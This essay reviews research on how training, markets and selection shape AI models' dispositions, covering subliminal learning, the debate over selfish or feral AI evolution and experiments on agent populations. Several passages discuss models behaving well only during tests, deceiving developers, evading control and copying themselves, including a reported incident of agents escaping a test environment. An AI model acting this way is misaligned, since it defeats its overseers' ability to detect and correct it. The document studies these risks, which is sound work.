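In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest, without showing it the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers with cats. If this happened routinely, a developer could read every line of the training data and still pass on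 a trait that nobody had chosen.

Researchers disagree about how often subliminal learning would happen. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), teacher and student must start from the same initial weights, and small alterations such as shuffling the numbers stop the transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the first claim on small models. When teacher and student started as copies of one model from Pythia, a family of research models, 97 per cent of the students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group did. The figure was 18 per cent when the models differed in size and 14 per cent when they came from different families. In the successful runs, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points between copies, and by only 2 or 3 points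 between models of different size or family.

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. Students still picked up 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in the Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in a second family, OLMo. Shared starting weights therefore seem to help a great deal but not to be necessary, and the order of the numbers matters less in some models than earlier work suggested.

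Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect matters much outside the laboratory. They attribute it to LoRA, a form of training that takes less computation because it keeps a model's weights fixed and adjusts only a small set of added ones. In their experiments the effect disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers under the prompt used in its training, in 13 per cent with no system prompt and in 20 per cent under a prompt for a different assistant. Before this training, the model had named them in 9 per cent. By the test applied earlier to the shop assistant, a preference that mostly vanishes when the system prompt changes is hardly a disposition. But Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they adjusted all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

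Most of these experiments also can't establish what the student has acquired. A student trained with an owl-loving teacher may have picked up the liking, or may only have become more likely to mention owls (*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 2026). In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student sometimes gained more of a different trait than of the one its teacher had. A teacher's own behavior doesn't reliably show how much it will pass on, either. When Tang and colleagues rewrote a teacher's training documents in the first person, the teacher's preference grew stronger and the student's grew weaker.

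The risk is probably greatest for a developer that builds each release from a copy of the last, and smallest for one that starts from scratch or learns from a rival's model. Tang and colleagues are more worried about a newer form of distillation, in which the teacher scores text the student writes. This method passed on preferences more consistently and with less training, and developers increasingly use it.

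### Acquired preferences and inherent values

Heylighen accepts that models take on preferences from text and ratings, but denies that this gives them values of their own. His argument starts with living things, which must keep rebuilding themselves from food, water and oxygen or die. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this process autopoiesis, or self-production. Natural selection removed the organisms that failed to maintain it and left the rest with drives toward whatever sustains them and away from whatever threatens them. Heylighen thinks the difference between good and bad begins with these drives.

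A language model produces answers rather than itself. People maintain its electricity and cooling, and it stops if the power fails. Its users supply its goals. Heylighen concludes that it has acquired preferences, which prompts elicit, but lacks inherent values, which would persist and influence it outside its interactions with users.

If he is right, at least one of the four human routes, the direct response to wealth or want, is unavailable to language models. They can't grow rich or go hungry, though they can imitate people who do. Cultural transmission is still possible, because it only requires a teacher.

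Hanson thinks teaching is enough to give AI systems our values. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases Hanson's argument to Katja Grace, an AI researcher. Hanson argued that companies will make AI systems act as if they held our values, because such systems sell best. Adults likewise put children in situations that press them to behave as if they shared the adults' values, and eventually the children do share them. He saw no reason why it should work differently for AI.

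Hanson is right that a value someone was taught is still a value. The Greek villager whom Morris met had learned the view that wives should walk, and Heylighen himself counts social norms among the things that guide human choices. But social pressure works on children through motives they already have, including a fear of exclusion and a wish for approval. Training changes a model's weights directly and requires no such motives, only the capacity to produce the answer that earns the reward.

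Hanson's history of morals also fits Heylighen's distinction fairly well. In Hanson's account, people could drift back toward forager ways because they had dispositions older than their farmer training. The nearest equivalent in a language model is whatever dispositions remain from pretraining, and those also came from outside the model.

Heylighen is less convincing on persistence. A model's weights stay the same between conversations, so a disposition from training can appear with every user, perhaps more regularly than most people's convictions do. He also limits his claim to present systems and thinks researchers may one day simulate networks that maintain themselves. An AI agent that had to earn money for its own computing would already be a harder case for his claim, even if it only imitated concern for its survival.

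This doesn't settle whether AI systems will acquire dispositions that suit the economy, since acquired preferences could suit it as well as inherent ones. Heylighen's argument bears on the stronger reading of step 3, in which the systems hold values the way the old man did.

### A release cycle in Price's terms

The Price equation shows how much a developer's control over training matters. Suppose models are scored from 0 to 1 on how readily they agree with the user. Half the models on the market score 0.8 and half score 0.2, so the average is 0.5. Customers much prefer the agreeable models, so each of those gets three successors and each of the others gets one.

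The average number of successors is 2, and the covariance between the trait and the number of successors is 0.3, so selection contributes 0.3/2 = 0.15 to the change. If successors resembled their predecessors exactly, the average score would rise from 0.5 to 0.65. But if every developer trains every successor to a score of 0.3, whatever the predecessor's score, Δz is −0.5 for the agreeable models and +0.1 for the others. The average of w Δz is then 0.5 × 3 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = −0.70, and dividing by 2 gives −0.35. The total change is 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.20, so the average score falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

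A stronger preference among customers makes no difference. If agreeable models got nine successors each, the selection part would be 0.24 and the transmission part −0.44, which again add up to −0.20. The algebra shows why. If every successor ends up at a level c, then Δz = c − z, and the two parts are

Cov(w, z)/w̄ = E(wz)/w̄ − z̄

E(w Δz)/w̄ = c − E(wz)/w̄

The term E(wz)/w̄, which contains the market's whole influence, cancels, and the change is c − z̄.

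This result assumes that training completely erases the predecessor's score. If training closed half the distance to the target, the market would first raise the average to 0.65 and training would then lower it to 0.475. If training closed a fifth of the distance, the average would end up higher than it started, at 0.58. With these numbers, the average rises overall whenever training closes less than about 43 per cent of the distance. Synthetic data from a predecessor, distillation and shared starting weights can all pass on the predecessor's traits despite the developer's training.

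A company that sees agreeable models sell well may also raise its target for agreeableness to 0.6 in the next model. The average will then rise to 0.6 even though training works perfectly. Control over training therefore protects a trait from the market only as long as the market doesn't change the developer's aims.

### How far training misses

How closely an AI model's behavior matches its developer's design is a matter of degree, and OpenAI has published a measurement of it. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short test conversations with help from OpenAI's models, covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one conversation, a business has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The business's instruction ranks higher, so a compliant model writes one. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each answer from 1 to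 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The scores improved with GPT-5 and then levelled off, so the newest model in the table still missed the specification on about one test in eight. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because the tests treat trivial and serious clauses alike, use everyday requests rather than trick questions, and judge older models against a specification that OpenAI partly wrote after training them. The overall compliance rate also doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or consistently favour pleasing the customer. This matters because scattered errors would roughly cancel out over many releases, while consistent ones would add up.

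OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. Training lags behind new versions of the document, can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and can't cover every situation that users will create. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes.

That last problem can be severe. Betley and colleagues found in 2025, as Nief and colleagues report, that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned, acting against its developers' intentions well outside that task. This counts against Heylighen's claim that unethical answers are too improbable for a language model to produce. They may be improbable after ordinary training, but a little further training can evidently change that. One possible reason is that models learn conduct in bundles, as Jansson says they learn beliefs, so training one behavior also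 brings in the behaviors that usually go with it.

Commercial pressure on one skill could therefore change conduct that no customer paid for. A firm might fine-tune a model to bargain hard with suppliers and find that it had also become less honest with the firm's own staff. Economic pressure would have caused the dishonesty even though nobody chose it.

### Holding values fixed

Developers can also keep a model exactly as it is. Anyone who has its weights can copy them perfectly, whereas parents can't pass on their dispositions to a child exactly. In a population of identical copies, the transmission part of Price's equation is zero because nothing changes in copying, and the selection part is zero because there are no differences to select. The economy could change completely without changing the population's average disposition. A developer could get much the same result across generations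 of models by training every successor to the same target.

This outcome, in which values stay fixed for a very long time and stop responding to circumstances, is called value lock-in. It can happen without anyone intending it. Jansson's examples of lock-in include the QWERTY keyboard and the railway gauges that still differ between neighbouring countries. Both survived because people had built so much around them. Businesses that organise their work around one AI model's habits might resist changes to those habits for the same reason.

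In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace asks Hanson whether people don't want what they value to persist. Hanson answers that trying to settle the values of all our descendants would be like trying, in 1960, to settle what every future computer could be. He would accept descendants whose values seem very strange to us, and he expects them to be adapted to their circumstances anyway. Grace replies that engineers in 1960 did build the computers they wanted. Much of this argument is about whether people should want lock-in rather than whether they could achieve it.

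Developers are currently far from holding their systems' values fixed. OpenAI lets anyone on its staff propose changes to the Model Spec and revises it as products and public feedback change, and Anthropic has replaced its constitution with a very different one. Even if a developer froze a model's weights, customers could still change its conduct by writing new system prompts. An owner who wanted to hold values fixed would have to keep running the old weights, or retrain to the old target, after rivals with other values had begun to earn more. The owner would need enough money to bear the loss or enough power to stop the rivals.

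## Whether AI systems are under natural selection

An owner who keeps a model's values fixed has to worry about rival models only if they spread at the expense of the owner's. That would be differential reproduction, one of Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The other two, variation and heredity, seem to hold. But we can conclude little from this until we know what counts as a model's offspring and who decides how many it has.

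### What counts as offspring

A model reproduces most simply when someone runs another copy of it. The copies are identical, so they add no variation. If customers abandon two models for a third they like better, the average disposition among the copies in use changes once and then stays the same. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) treats most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution for this reason. Some spread faster than others, but most have no source of mutations.

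A developer can replace a model with a newly trained successor, which may inherit only some of its traits. A model's commercial success also depends on more than its conduct. A mediocre assistant installed on every office computer may spread further than a better one that customers have to look for. In such cases, the traits of the models that spread are weak evidence of what the economy rewards.

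Retirement is the closest thing an AI model has to death, though a developer that keeps the weights can reverse it. Text the model wrote also stays in circulation, and developers may train new models on it, so a tendency to flatter could outlast the model.

Selection among AI systems can look stronger or weaker depending on what we count. Counting running copies may show strong selection among a few unchanging models, while counting releases will show weaker selection and a lot of deliberate change.

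### Family trees of open models

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets outsiders produce offspring too. Many outsiders share the results on Hugging Face, the largest public store of such models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, arranged 1.86 million of these models into family trees. They collected each model's metadata, a short structured record of details such as its licence, languages, task and parent. They also collected model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits, for the 67 per cent of models that had them.

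One of the trees begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It has 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen are direct children, of which five are fine-tuned versions and thirteen are quantisations. Quantisations store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, have children themselves. Elsewhere on the platform, people add adapters (small sets of extra weights) or merge several models into one, which gives the merged model more than one parent.

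Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the terms in each pair of metadata records, giving more weight to rare terms. They used only the fine-tuning links, where each model has a single parent. Members of the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, the reverse of what one would expect from asexual organisms.

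Suppose a parent model scores z on some trait and each child scores z + m + e, where m is a shift in one direction shared by everyone adapting the model, and e is a random difference, independent for each child, with mean 0 and variance σ². The average squared difference is m² + σ² between parent and child, and 2σ² between two siblings. With random mutation alone, m is 0, so siblings differ more from each other than from their parent. They resemble each other more than they resemble their parent only if m² is greater than σ². The finding that they do therefore suggests that many people are changing the models in the same direction, which in Price's terms is a transmission effect.

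Laufer and colleagues also found that licences drifted from restrictive and commercial terms toward permissive ones, at times departing from the terms of the parent's licence. Multilingual models gave rise to ones that listed only English. Model cards got shorter and relied more on templates. The researchers suggest that a large market for English-language products may explain the shift to English. If so, the economy would be shaping models through the choices of the people who adapt them.

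None of these traits is a disposition, however. Uploaders write the metadata, so siblings may look alike partly because their uploaders follow the same conventions. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses the same Hugging Face data, with 3.02 million parent–child links of all kinds, to study models that handle both images and text, and it also relies on labels. Finding out whether honesty or deference runs in model families would require running the same behavioural tests on parents and their descendants.

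### The argument that competition favours selfish AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will tend to make AI systems selfish. He thinks that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions and will continue to. He expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and to leave more and more decisions to these agents, which he says will "tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". The philosophers Boudry and Friederich wrote their paper largely in reply to Hendrycks, and it describes his reasoning in some detail.

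In nature, altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when animals help relatives or receive favours in return. Hendrycks doubts that those circumstances would hold for AI systems far more capable than people. He also expects AI generations to pass much faster than biological ones, leaving humans little time to respond.

"Selfish" here describes a disposition to survive and spread at the expense of others. It doesn't imply intention, so a tapeworm counts as selfish.

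The weakest premise is that the most effective agents will be selfish. A firm might well prefer a purchasing agent that misleads suppliers, because it would get better prices, but the firm would not want the agent to mislead its own managers or resist replacement. Competition between firms therefore rewards agents that serve the firm, sometimes at other people's expense, rather than agents that serve themselves. Training an agent to mislead suppliers could still make it selfish, since narrow training can change a model's behavior more broadly.

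### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's loose definition but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

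Boudry and Friederich use a framework that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls Darwinian spaces. Godfrey-Smith compares processes with the standard biological case along several dimensions, rather than asking whether each one counts as natural selection. These dimensions include how accurately offspring copy their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on accident. Boudry and Friederich add the role of intelligent choice, which they consider the most important for AI. The table sets out the main differences they see.

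| Feature | Typical biological evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Recombination and rare copying errors, generally at most one per ten billion DNA letters per generation | Largely changes that developers design |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | Also from rivals' products and older models |
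| Choice of what reproduces | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

Borrowing between companies weakens selection, which works best on separate lines of descent. If every developer copies a useful technique within months, the developer that invented it gains little lasting advantage, and its models' other traits don't spread with the technique. Distillation is an exception because it can pass on a teacher model's traits along with its skills.

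Boudry and Friederich call an animal population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. A population that escapes human control goes feral, and blind selection takes over again. AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power or money. Boudry and Friederich say AI remains domesticated for now because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release.

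Domesticated animals can still be dangerous. Breeders selected some dogs for fighting, and an army could likewise select AI systems for killing. The army would be their breeder as long as it decided which ones to copy. The claim that breeders control AI therefore implies that its dispositions will reflect somebody's wishes, which may be unkind.

#### Markets and safety

Hendrycks could reply that competition leaves the breeders no choice. Boudry and Friederich counter that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although early critics expected competition to weaken its safety standards.

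These cases show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, but they depend on someone noticing the harm. A plane crash is public, and investigators can usually trace its causes. If an AI adviser slightly favours its maker's business partners in a million conversations, no single customer sees much wrong. Competition for customers removes the faults customers can see, but may leave or even reward hidden ones.

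Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has so many uses that regulators can't easily list the ways it might fail, as they can for a reactor, and that developers understand their models poorly. But breeders knew nothing about DNA for most of history and could still select effectively based on the traits they saw. They sometimes got unpleasant surprises, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

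#### Models that hide their dispositions

Breeding also depends on the breeder seeing the trait. A capable system that understood how developers chose between models might behave well only during tests. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system would have reason to do this, but object that the argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They add that an evolutionary explanation would need deception and selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against them.

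How far selection spreads a disposition depends on the number of generations. Suppose 2 per cent of models have a selfish disposition that tests miss, and that these models leave 10 per cent more successors than others because they win more contracts. If every successor inherits its predecessor's disposition, the selfish models' share rises to about 5 per cent after ten generations and 71 per cent after fifty. With a new release every three months, fifty generations take more than twelve years. An automated process that produced a generation every hour would take about two days.

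The example assumes perfect inheritance. If retraining removed the disposition from even a tenth of the selfish models' successors, its share would fall instead, even if the developers never detected it. So ordinary retraining offers some protection where testing fails, as long as it tends to reduce the hidden trait at least slightly.

The charge of circularity is less convincing. Training on human text or a badly chosen reward could create the first selfish disposition by accident, and selection would then only have to spread it. But that still requires the many generations that Boudry and Friederich ask for.

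### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, and an AI researcher, Luc Steels, published a paper in PNAS on evolvable AI, by which they mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, they distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

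This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral evolution, but *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, 2026) expresses less confidence that breeding will remain under control. It explains that people bred animals and plants for traits that didn't affect human control over their reproduction. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no better at escaping. Developers instead select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could make them better at deceiving people and avoiding control. Controllability would then change as a correlated trait, because it is tied to the trait under selection.

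Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. The analogy is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, so its skill gives it no means of affecting its operators. An agent that writes software and sends messages gains abilities that affect whether people can stop it. Still, Boudry is right that being able to escape doesn't mean being disposed to. The correlation that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe is more persuasive for the ability to escape than for the disposition, which is mostly what Boudry's argument is about.

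#### Many breeders

The three authors also object that Boudry and Friederich assume a central breeder. Anyone can copy and modify an open model cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions succeed. They think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that breeding has always been decentralized. Thousands of farmers, each making their own and often unconscious choices, produced the crops of the Middle Ages. He expects many breeders with different tastes to produce many kinds of AI, as they did with dogs, which would make it less likely that a single selfish type takes over.

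The Hugging Face study weakens the assumption that decentralised breeding leads to diversity. Its models came from a very large number of independent developers, yet their recorded traits drifted in common directions. Different breeders can evidently push traits in the same direction if they face the same market or find the same shortcuts convenient. The study measured labels rather than behaviour, so it doesn't show that selfishness would spread this way.

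Several kinds of selection can also act on the same model in turn. A developer may favour docility, then a social media platform may favour whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal may favour versions that evade filters. The three authors conclude that later stages can bring back selfish traits that the developer had removed. Boudry objects that people still choose the traits in each case, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and that calling such models selfish would be like saying that poodles manipulate people by being fluffy.

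Boudry's point is sound as an explanation, but it offers little comfort to the people affected. If companies profit from an assistant that encourages compulsive use, it will spread whether or not anyone calls its dispositions selfish.

#### How close present systems are

The parties agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but disagree about how near it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to methods that come closer to open-ended evolution, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code. Boudry notes that scores on coding tests chosen by humans largely determine which agents produce offspring, so he classes the system as breeding.

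He presented his case in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026), and PNAS published a condensed version in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make four main points in *Reply to Boudry*. First, the possible harm is so great that governments should act before the evidence is certain. Second, developers can evaluate complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Third, deception gives a system leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to replicate. Fourth, researchers have already shown systems copying themselves without explicit prompting and by exploiting security flaws. The three authors concede that this ability did not evolve, but they think it could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

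Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), answers that precaution has downsides too. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution. He accepts that developers judge AI by its outward behaviour, but points out that dog breeders judged dogs the same way for thousands of years. He thinks language models only reproduce the appearance of deception, because they learned from people who deceive. Deception helps an animal spread its genes, but a deployed language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

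That last claim is too strong, because the loop that Boudry says is missing does exist in a rudimentary form. If a model wins higher ratings by hiding its mistakes, the developer may deploy it more widely and train successors on its answers. Its deception then affects what gets copied, even if the model does not aim at this. The effect is probably weak compared with the developer's other choices, and developers who catch a model deceiving people usually try to train the behaviour out.

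A reader commented that his essay was already out of date. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which the reader took as evidence of self-preservation and replication. METR (August 2026) judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test was scored. The incident is strong evidence that agents can get past their developers' controls, but feral evolution would also require them to keep making copies of themselves, with differences that later copies inherit.

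Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing how evolvable a system is alongside the usual checks on its capabilities and biases. The assessment would cover both the model and the tools and processes around it. This seems sensible, since the same weights could be under firm control in one company and copying themselves freely elsewhere.

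If some systems escaped human control, trying to remove them could favour the ones that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but expects that some will eventually escape anyway. He thinks the most likely result is a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Most computer viruses don't evolve, however, so their record is only a rough guide.

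### How the economy would reach AI values

Under breeder control, the economy affects the dispositions of AI systems only through what the breeders want. Developers want to sell their models, customers want useful work, and regulators may want something else. If the economy changes, these wants may change too, and developers may train the next models differently. Step 2 of the argument for an era-based forecast, that economic forces act on AI systems, then holds indirectly.

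Step 3, that those forces push AI values in the same directions as human values, doesn't follow. A sheepdog is suited to a shepherd's life, but it doesn't share the shepherd's values about inheritance or the duties of a wife. Breeders selected it for traits that were useful to the shepherd, which aren't the traits that made the shepherd successful. Similarly, an economy that rewards ambition and independence in managers may reward obedience in the AI systems they use.

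The forecast might still be right in one respect. Ranalli argues that some of what Morris calls farming values served the people who owned the farms. If landowners wanted deference from peasants and companies want it from AI systems, peasants and AI systems could become similarly obedient. That similarity would come from what landowners and companies want, so we could not infer from it whether AI systems will share other farming values, such as a liking for tradition or tolerance of violence.

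In feral evolution, people would no longer choose which AI systems get copied. Systems that obtained more computing power, by earning money or by stealing it, would leave more copies. The economy would then shape their dispositions directly, much as a poor harvest shaped those of a farming village, but the traits it favoured might have no counterpart in human history.

Tierra, a digital world created by the ecologist Tom Ray, is a small example of natural selection among programs. Its organisms were short computer programs that copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processing time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how shorter programs that copied themselves faster evolved first. Parasites followed, which needed other programs to reproduce, and then hyper-parasites, defences and some cooperation. These outcomes are far more like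 the relations between species than like the values of foragers or farmers.

Unlike Tierra's programs, however, an escaped language model would start with dispositions toward people that its developers had trained into it. Another reader of Boudry's essays makes a similar point about dogs. Feral dogs differ from wolves because people bred their ancestors, and they are still more likely to lick a person than to bite. Feral AI systems might stay helpful or deferential for some time. How long would depend on how much those habits hindered them in competing for resources, and on how faithfully the systems copied themselves.

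AI systems might also come to design their own successors, which would fit neither description. Boudry and Friederich think such systems would choose their successors' traits with foresight, perhaps with far more control than humans have ever had over their own evolution. Blind selection would therefore matter less, but some designers could still have more successors than others. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this kind of evolution by replacing random mutation with deliberate design. In this model, the traits of later systems depend on how well earlier ones design and propagate their descendants.

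Suppose one system designs cautious successors and another designs successors that will take any paid work. If the second kind earns more computing power, its designer's preferences will become common, even though each system made the successors it preferred. The economy would then favour some preferences about successors over others. Human parents have had some influence over their children's dispositions, as in Doepke and Zilibotti's model, but they have never been able to choose them outright.

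## Experiments on selection among AI agents

Arguments about whether AI systems evolve have relied largely on comparisons with dogs, crops and computer viruses. Some researchers have instead built small markets and games in which successful agents leave copies and unsuccessful ones disappear. Most of these agents run on language models with fixed weights, so selection has to act on something else, such as the agents' instructions.

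### An arithmetic market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for money. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent was asked to multiply the same two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

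The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a descendant of one of the five most profitable agents, chosen at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 created the descendant by rewriting the parent's system prompt, following an instruction that allowed almost any change and didn't mention the market. The agents never learned the rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't plan for survival.

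In the accuracy market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer and could write as much as they liked. In the token market, they paid one unit for each token they wrote (a word or piece of a word) and nothing for wrong answers. The researchers also ran a neutral condition in which no money changed hands, and each round they replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each version ten times.

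| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral condition | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, where agents paid nothing for mistakes. Without a calculator, the model does long multiplication by writing out the steps, and agents whose prompts discouraged this saved money but got the answer wrong. Prompts from the last rounds included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" in the token market, and "Double-check your calculations" in the accuracy market.

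The payment rules imply that an agent in the accuracy market broke even with 80 per cent of its answers right, and the population's accuracy ended well above that. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The average agent was still losing money at 160 tokens, so a longer experiment might have pushed both token use and accuracy lower.

The neutral condition estimates the effect of rewriting alone, which in Price's terms is the transmission part of the change. Accuracy rose by 29 points even though nothing rewarded it, perhaps because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. The rise was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests (p = 0.117), but ten runs may be too few to detect it. Rewriting may therefore explain some of the improvement in the accuracy market, though probably less than the neutral figures suggest,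 because bankruptcies there averaged only 0.74 a round, so fewer prompts were rewritten.

The token market gives clearer evidence of selection, because accuracy fell there even though rewriting tended to raise it. Losses there also eliminated most families of prompts. In eight of the ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

Pilgrim and colleagues used a single model and a single task, and they adjusted settings such as the population size in a pilot run. Their market is also unrealistic in one important way, because its customers keep paying for wrong answers. They acknowledge that verification would protect against this, and that some work goes unchecked. The experiment shows that selection among prompts can ruin a trait the market doesn't reward, but it can't show how often this happens in real markets.

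Engineers already use similar selection on purpose. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a system whose engineers exercise breeder control through a market. Agents that contribute to a successful result accumulate wealth, live longer and more often become the parents of new variants. In one run, the agents that carried out tasks and wrote final answers produced many descendants, while those that planned or searched the literature produced few.

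#### Why an unpriced trait moves

Across the 1,751 agents in the arithmetic experiment, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. It was similar within each condition, from 0.78 to 0.82. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute the correlation to the model rather than to selection, and call token use and accuracy correlated traits.

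The Price equation shows why selection on one of them moves the other. Let x be an agent's token use and y its accuracy, and suppose the number of copies it leaves depends only on tokens, so that w = a − bx, with b greater than 0. If the copies are exact, average accuracy changes by

Δȳ = Cov(w, y)/w̄ = −b Cov(x, y)/w̄.

Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula for w, but it falls whenever x and y covary positively. Suppose half the agents write 400 tokens and are right 60 per cent of the time, while the other half write 200 tokens and are right 20 per cent of the time. If each terse agent leaves three copies and each wordy one leaves one, average token use falls from 300 to 250 and accuracy from 40 to 30 per cent. If both groups were equally accurate, accuracy would stay the same.

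Accuracy does not always depend on how many tokens an agent uses. An agent with a calculator could probably answer correctly in a few tokens, so a charge per token would do little harm to its accuracy.

### Cooperation over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had earlier studied whether agents would evolve generosity. Twelve agents, each with 10 units, played 12 rounds of a donor game. In each round, one agent in a pair could give units to the other, who received double the amount. Agents alternated between giving and receiving. If everyone always gave everything, the agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units, but an agent could do better in the short run by keeping its own units and accepting gifts.

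No two agents met twice, so generosity could benefit an agent only through its reputation. Donors could see how much the recipient had given its last partner, and how that partner had treated its own previous partner, going back at most three rounds. Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before play. The richer half then survived, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, which resembles cultural transmission among people. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, these agents knew their goal and the rule for survival.

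After ten generations, only the Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations had become more cooperative on average, and they did so in three runs out of five. In those three runs, the first generation gave away between 50 and 54 per cent of its holdings, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. There may be a threshold of initial giving above which cooperation grows, but five runs are too few to establish one. The GPT-4o populations grew slightly poorer in every run, and the Gemini 1.5 Flash populations showed little lasting improvement. One tenth-generation Claude agent planned to open with a gift of 62 per cent, while a GPT-4o agent planned to open with 6 per cent.

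In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. This option made Claude's populations richer and Gemini's much poorer, because Gemini's agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and Claude's in less than 0.1 per cent.

Vallinder and Hughes themselves raise the main objection to reading these results as selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had just read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The populations may therefore have changed because of how each model rewrites advice, regardless of which agents survived. There is also some sign of selection. In the best Claude run, survival increasingly favoured generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But the experiment had no neutral condition, so it can't separate the two effects.

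Under either explanation, the same rules produced opposite trends in different models. A forecaster who knew only the incentives would have predicted the same trend for all three.

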